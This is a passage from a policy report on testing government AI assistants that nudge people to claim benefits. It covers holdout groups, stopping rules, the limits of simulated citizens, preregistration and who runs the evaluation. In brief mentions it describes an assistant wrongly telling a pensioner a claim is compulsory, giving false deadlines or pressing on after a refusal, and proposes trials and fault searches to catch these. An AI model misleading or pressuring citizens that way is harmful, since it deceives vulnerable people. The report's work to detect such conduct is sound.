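| A new model | The same, with the old and new models running side by side |
| A new capability, such as memory, reminders or submitting claims | A full new trial |

The agency should also keep a random tenth of users on the neutral version after launch. If 100,000 eligible people use the assistant in a year, this comparison can detect an effect of about 1.1 percentage points, so the agency would have some chance of noticing if the nudge stopped working or began to backfire. If the nudge truly raises claims by 1.4 points, about 140 people in the neutral group would miss out on a claim. The agency can limit this harm by choosing a new tenth each year and offering the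 encouraging version to people who leave the neutral group.

Privacy makes this testing harder than counting replies to a letter. Most of the analysis needs only a code for each household, the version it got, the dates and whether it claimed. The agency can store those records separately from the conversations and keep the text of only a random sample, with names removed, deleting it after, say, 90 days. Auditors should still treat the text as personal, because someone who describes a bereavement and a fall in a small village may be easy to identify without a name.

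The plan should also say when to stop the trial. If officials check the results ten times during a trial and stop as soon as they see a significant gain, the chance of a false success rises from 5% to about 19%. They should fix the number of checks in advance and demand stronger evidence at each one. Stopping for harm should require less evidence. One confirmed case of the assistant telling a pensioner that a claim is compulsory is enough reason to pause it and look for other cases.

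### Can simulated citizens replace a trial?

Some governments now test messages on simulated citizens, which are language models told to respond as particular kinds of people. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* (September 2026) describes Echo, a tool whose personas draw on transcripts of real focus groups. An official pastes in a draft and reads the personas' reactions. When staff tried it on an announcement about wage subsidies, the persona of a small-business owner objected to costs and regulation, and another persona asked what would change once the subsidies ended. GovTech calls such reactions "hypotheses, not conclusions" and uses them to prepare for focus groups, not to replace them.

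That caution is justified. *From Synthetic to Human* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested chatbots and written statements that promoted greener behaviour on 1,200 real people, 1,200 simulations of real participants and 1,200 invented ones. The simulated and invented participants changed their views significantly, while the real people barely changed theirs. The project in the United Arab Emirates also often overestimated effects.

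Simulations seem better at ranking messages than at estimating how well they work. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a study in *Nature* led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, covered 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. But the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, as Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology explains in a commentary. If a department planned its trial around a simulated gain of 1.4 points and the true gain was 0.7, it would need nearly four times as many people as it expected.

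Those were survey experiments, and predicting what people do is harder. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) simulated 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that covered 62 countries. On a 100-point scale, three models missed the real effects by about 9 points on average, twice the error of simple statistical methods and more than six times the size of the average government nudge. The errors were largest for actions. Belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with action among real participants (0.11), but the correlation was much stronger among one model's simulated participants (0.39). Similarly, a simulated pensioner could agree that a claim makes sense and then send off the form, when a real pensioner who agreed would not send it.

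Li and Ji also found that simulations with more realistic answers were hardly any better at predicting effects. They used small, older models, and current ones may do better, but an agency would need real trials to find out. *Beyond WEIRD* (2025) found that synthetic survey participants in three countries tended to be more financially literate than real people, which makes them poor substitutes for pensioners who don't claim benefits because the rules confuse them.

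Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, separate exploratory uses of simulated participants from confirmatory ones, which need stronger assumptions. For a state assistant, the best exploratory use is probably to look for faults. Staff could have thousands of simulated pensioners misunderstand the savings rules, lose their temper or refuse to claim, then search the assistant's replies for false deadlines and for arguments that continue after a refusal. This would be useful even if the simulations couldn't predict how many real people will claim.

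### Publishing every result

A sound trial can still mislead the public if the agency ran 19 others and didn't report them. If officials test 20 prompts that have no effect, each against its own control group, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant gain. This problem will probably be worse for assistants than it was for letters, because an official can write 20 prompts in an afternoon, while testing 20 letters takes months of design and printing.

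The American nudge units avoided it by keeping records of every trial, including the failures. The Office of Evaluation Sciences promises in its *OES Evaluation Policy* to keep a public record of every evaluation and to publicise all its findings, including null and unwelcome ones. Staff post an analysis plan before they work with the data, and a second analyst who hasn't seen the results repeats the analysis. The office measures outcomes using only existing administrative data, which suits benefit claims but would leave out the wellbeing survey.

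Britain's Evaluation Registry lists more than 1,400 completed evaluations and more than 400 that are planned or under way. Central departments must register an evaluation within 12 weeks of approving it and before they collect any data, according to Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink in *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research*, official guidance updated in May 2026. An entry needs little more than a title, the type of evaluation, a short description and an expected publication date. Registration makes it harder to hide a whole trial, but a department could still measure five outcomes and report only the best one.

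A full, dated plan prevents that. Blumenau and colleagues ask departments to store such plans internally and to publish them where the benefits justify the effort. According to Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes ‘significantly revised’ Magenta Book*, the government's main evaluation manual now also recommends registering protocols in advance. Agencies should normally publish their plans for trials that steer citizens through an assistant. The record should contain the exact prompts, the model, the number of people in each group, all planned outcomes and every version that reached real users, including those the agency dropped early.

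### Who should run the evaluation

An agency that has announced an assistant and the company that supplies it both have an interest in good results. A central evaluation unit is better placed to run the tests, but it may not be independent enough. The Office of Evaluation Sciences belongs to the General Services Administration, which also operates America.gov. Britain's Evaluation Task Force is a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, and the Cabinet Office is building AI tools for young jobseekers.

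Independence also depends on money. The Office of Evaluation Sciences says it keeps control over which projects it takes on and whether it releases the results. That control is valuable, but a government can still close an evaluation office or cut its budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Next for Federal Evidence-Based Policymaking* describes cancelled evaluation contracts and the loss of federal evaluation jobs in sweeping layoffs.

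A university team or a national audit office would be a better choice to evaluate high-stakes trials, provided that it has guaranteed funding, access to the claim records and a right to publish by a fixed date. The agency's engineers would still have to assign people to versions, but the evaluators could check the assignment code. The agency could correct factual errors and ask the evaluators to remove personal or security details, but a minister could not block an embarrassing result.

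### The burden on harmless improvements

Officials can reasonably object that rules like these would hold up useful changes. Correcting a phone number should not require a trial with 35,400 households. If 100,000 eligible people use the assistant in a year, and a new sentence would raise claims by 1.4 percentage points, a six-month delay would mean about 700 fewer claims. Agencies routinely send out untested letters, so strict rules for assistants could lead them to keep bad wording because replacing it would require a trial.

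A randomised trial loses fewer claims than this suggests, because half the users can get the new sentence on the first day. The six-month loss falls from 700 claims to 350, and if the sentence does harm, the trial protects half the users from it. The software can assign versions automatically, and the department already records claims. Officials also keep some flexibility after registering a plan. In *Preregistration as a Tool for Strengthening Federal Evaluation*, the Office of Evaluation Sciences explains that staff can update a plan if they document the change, and can still explore the data for unexpected results if they label them as exploratory.

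The rules should also let engineers correct facts and repair links straight away, with only automated checks, but require a randomised trial when officials choose wording, ranking or reminders for their effect on what people do. Blumenau and colleagues take a similar approach to transparency, with lighter requirements for small, cheap evaluations and stricter ones for costly or high-profile policies.

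Small agencies have too few users to test nudges quickly on their own. A council with 2,000 eligible users a year would need almost 12 years to compare two versions of its assistant properly, but twelve councils of that size using the same assistant could do it together in one year.
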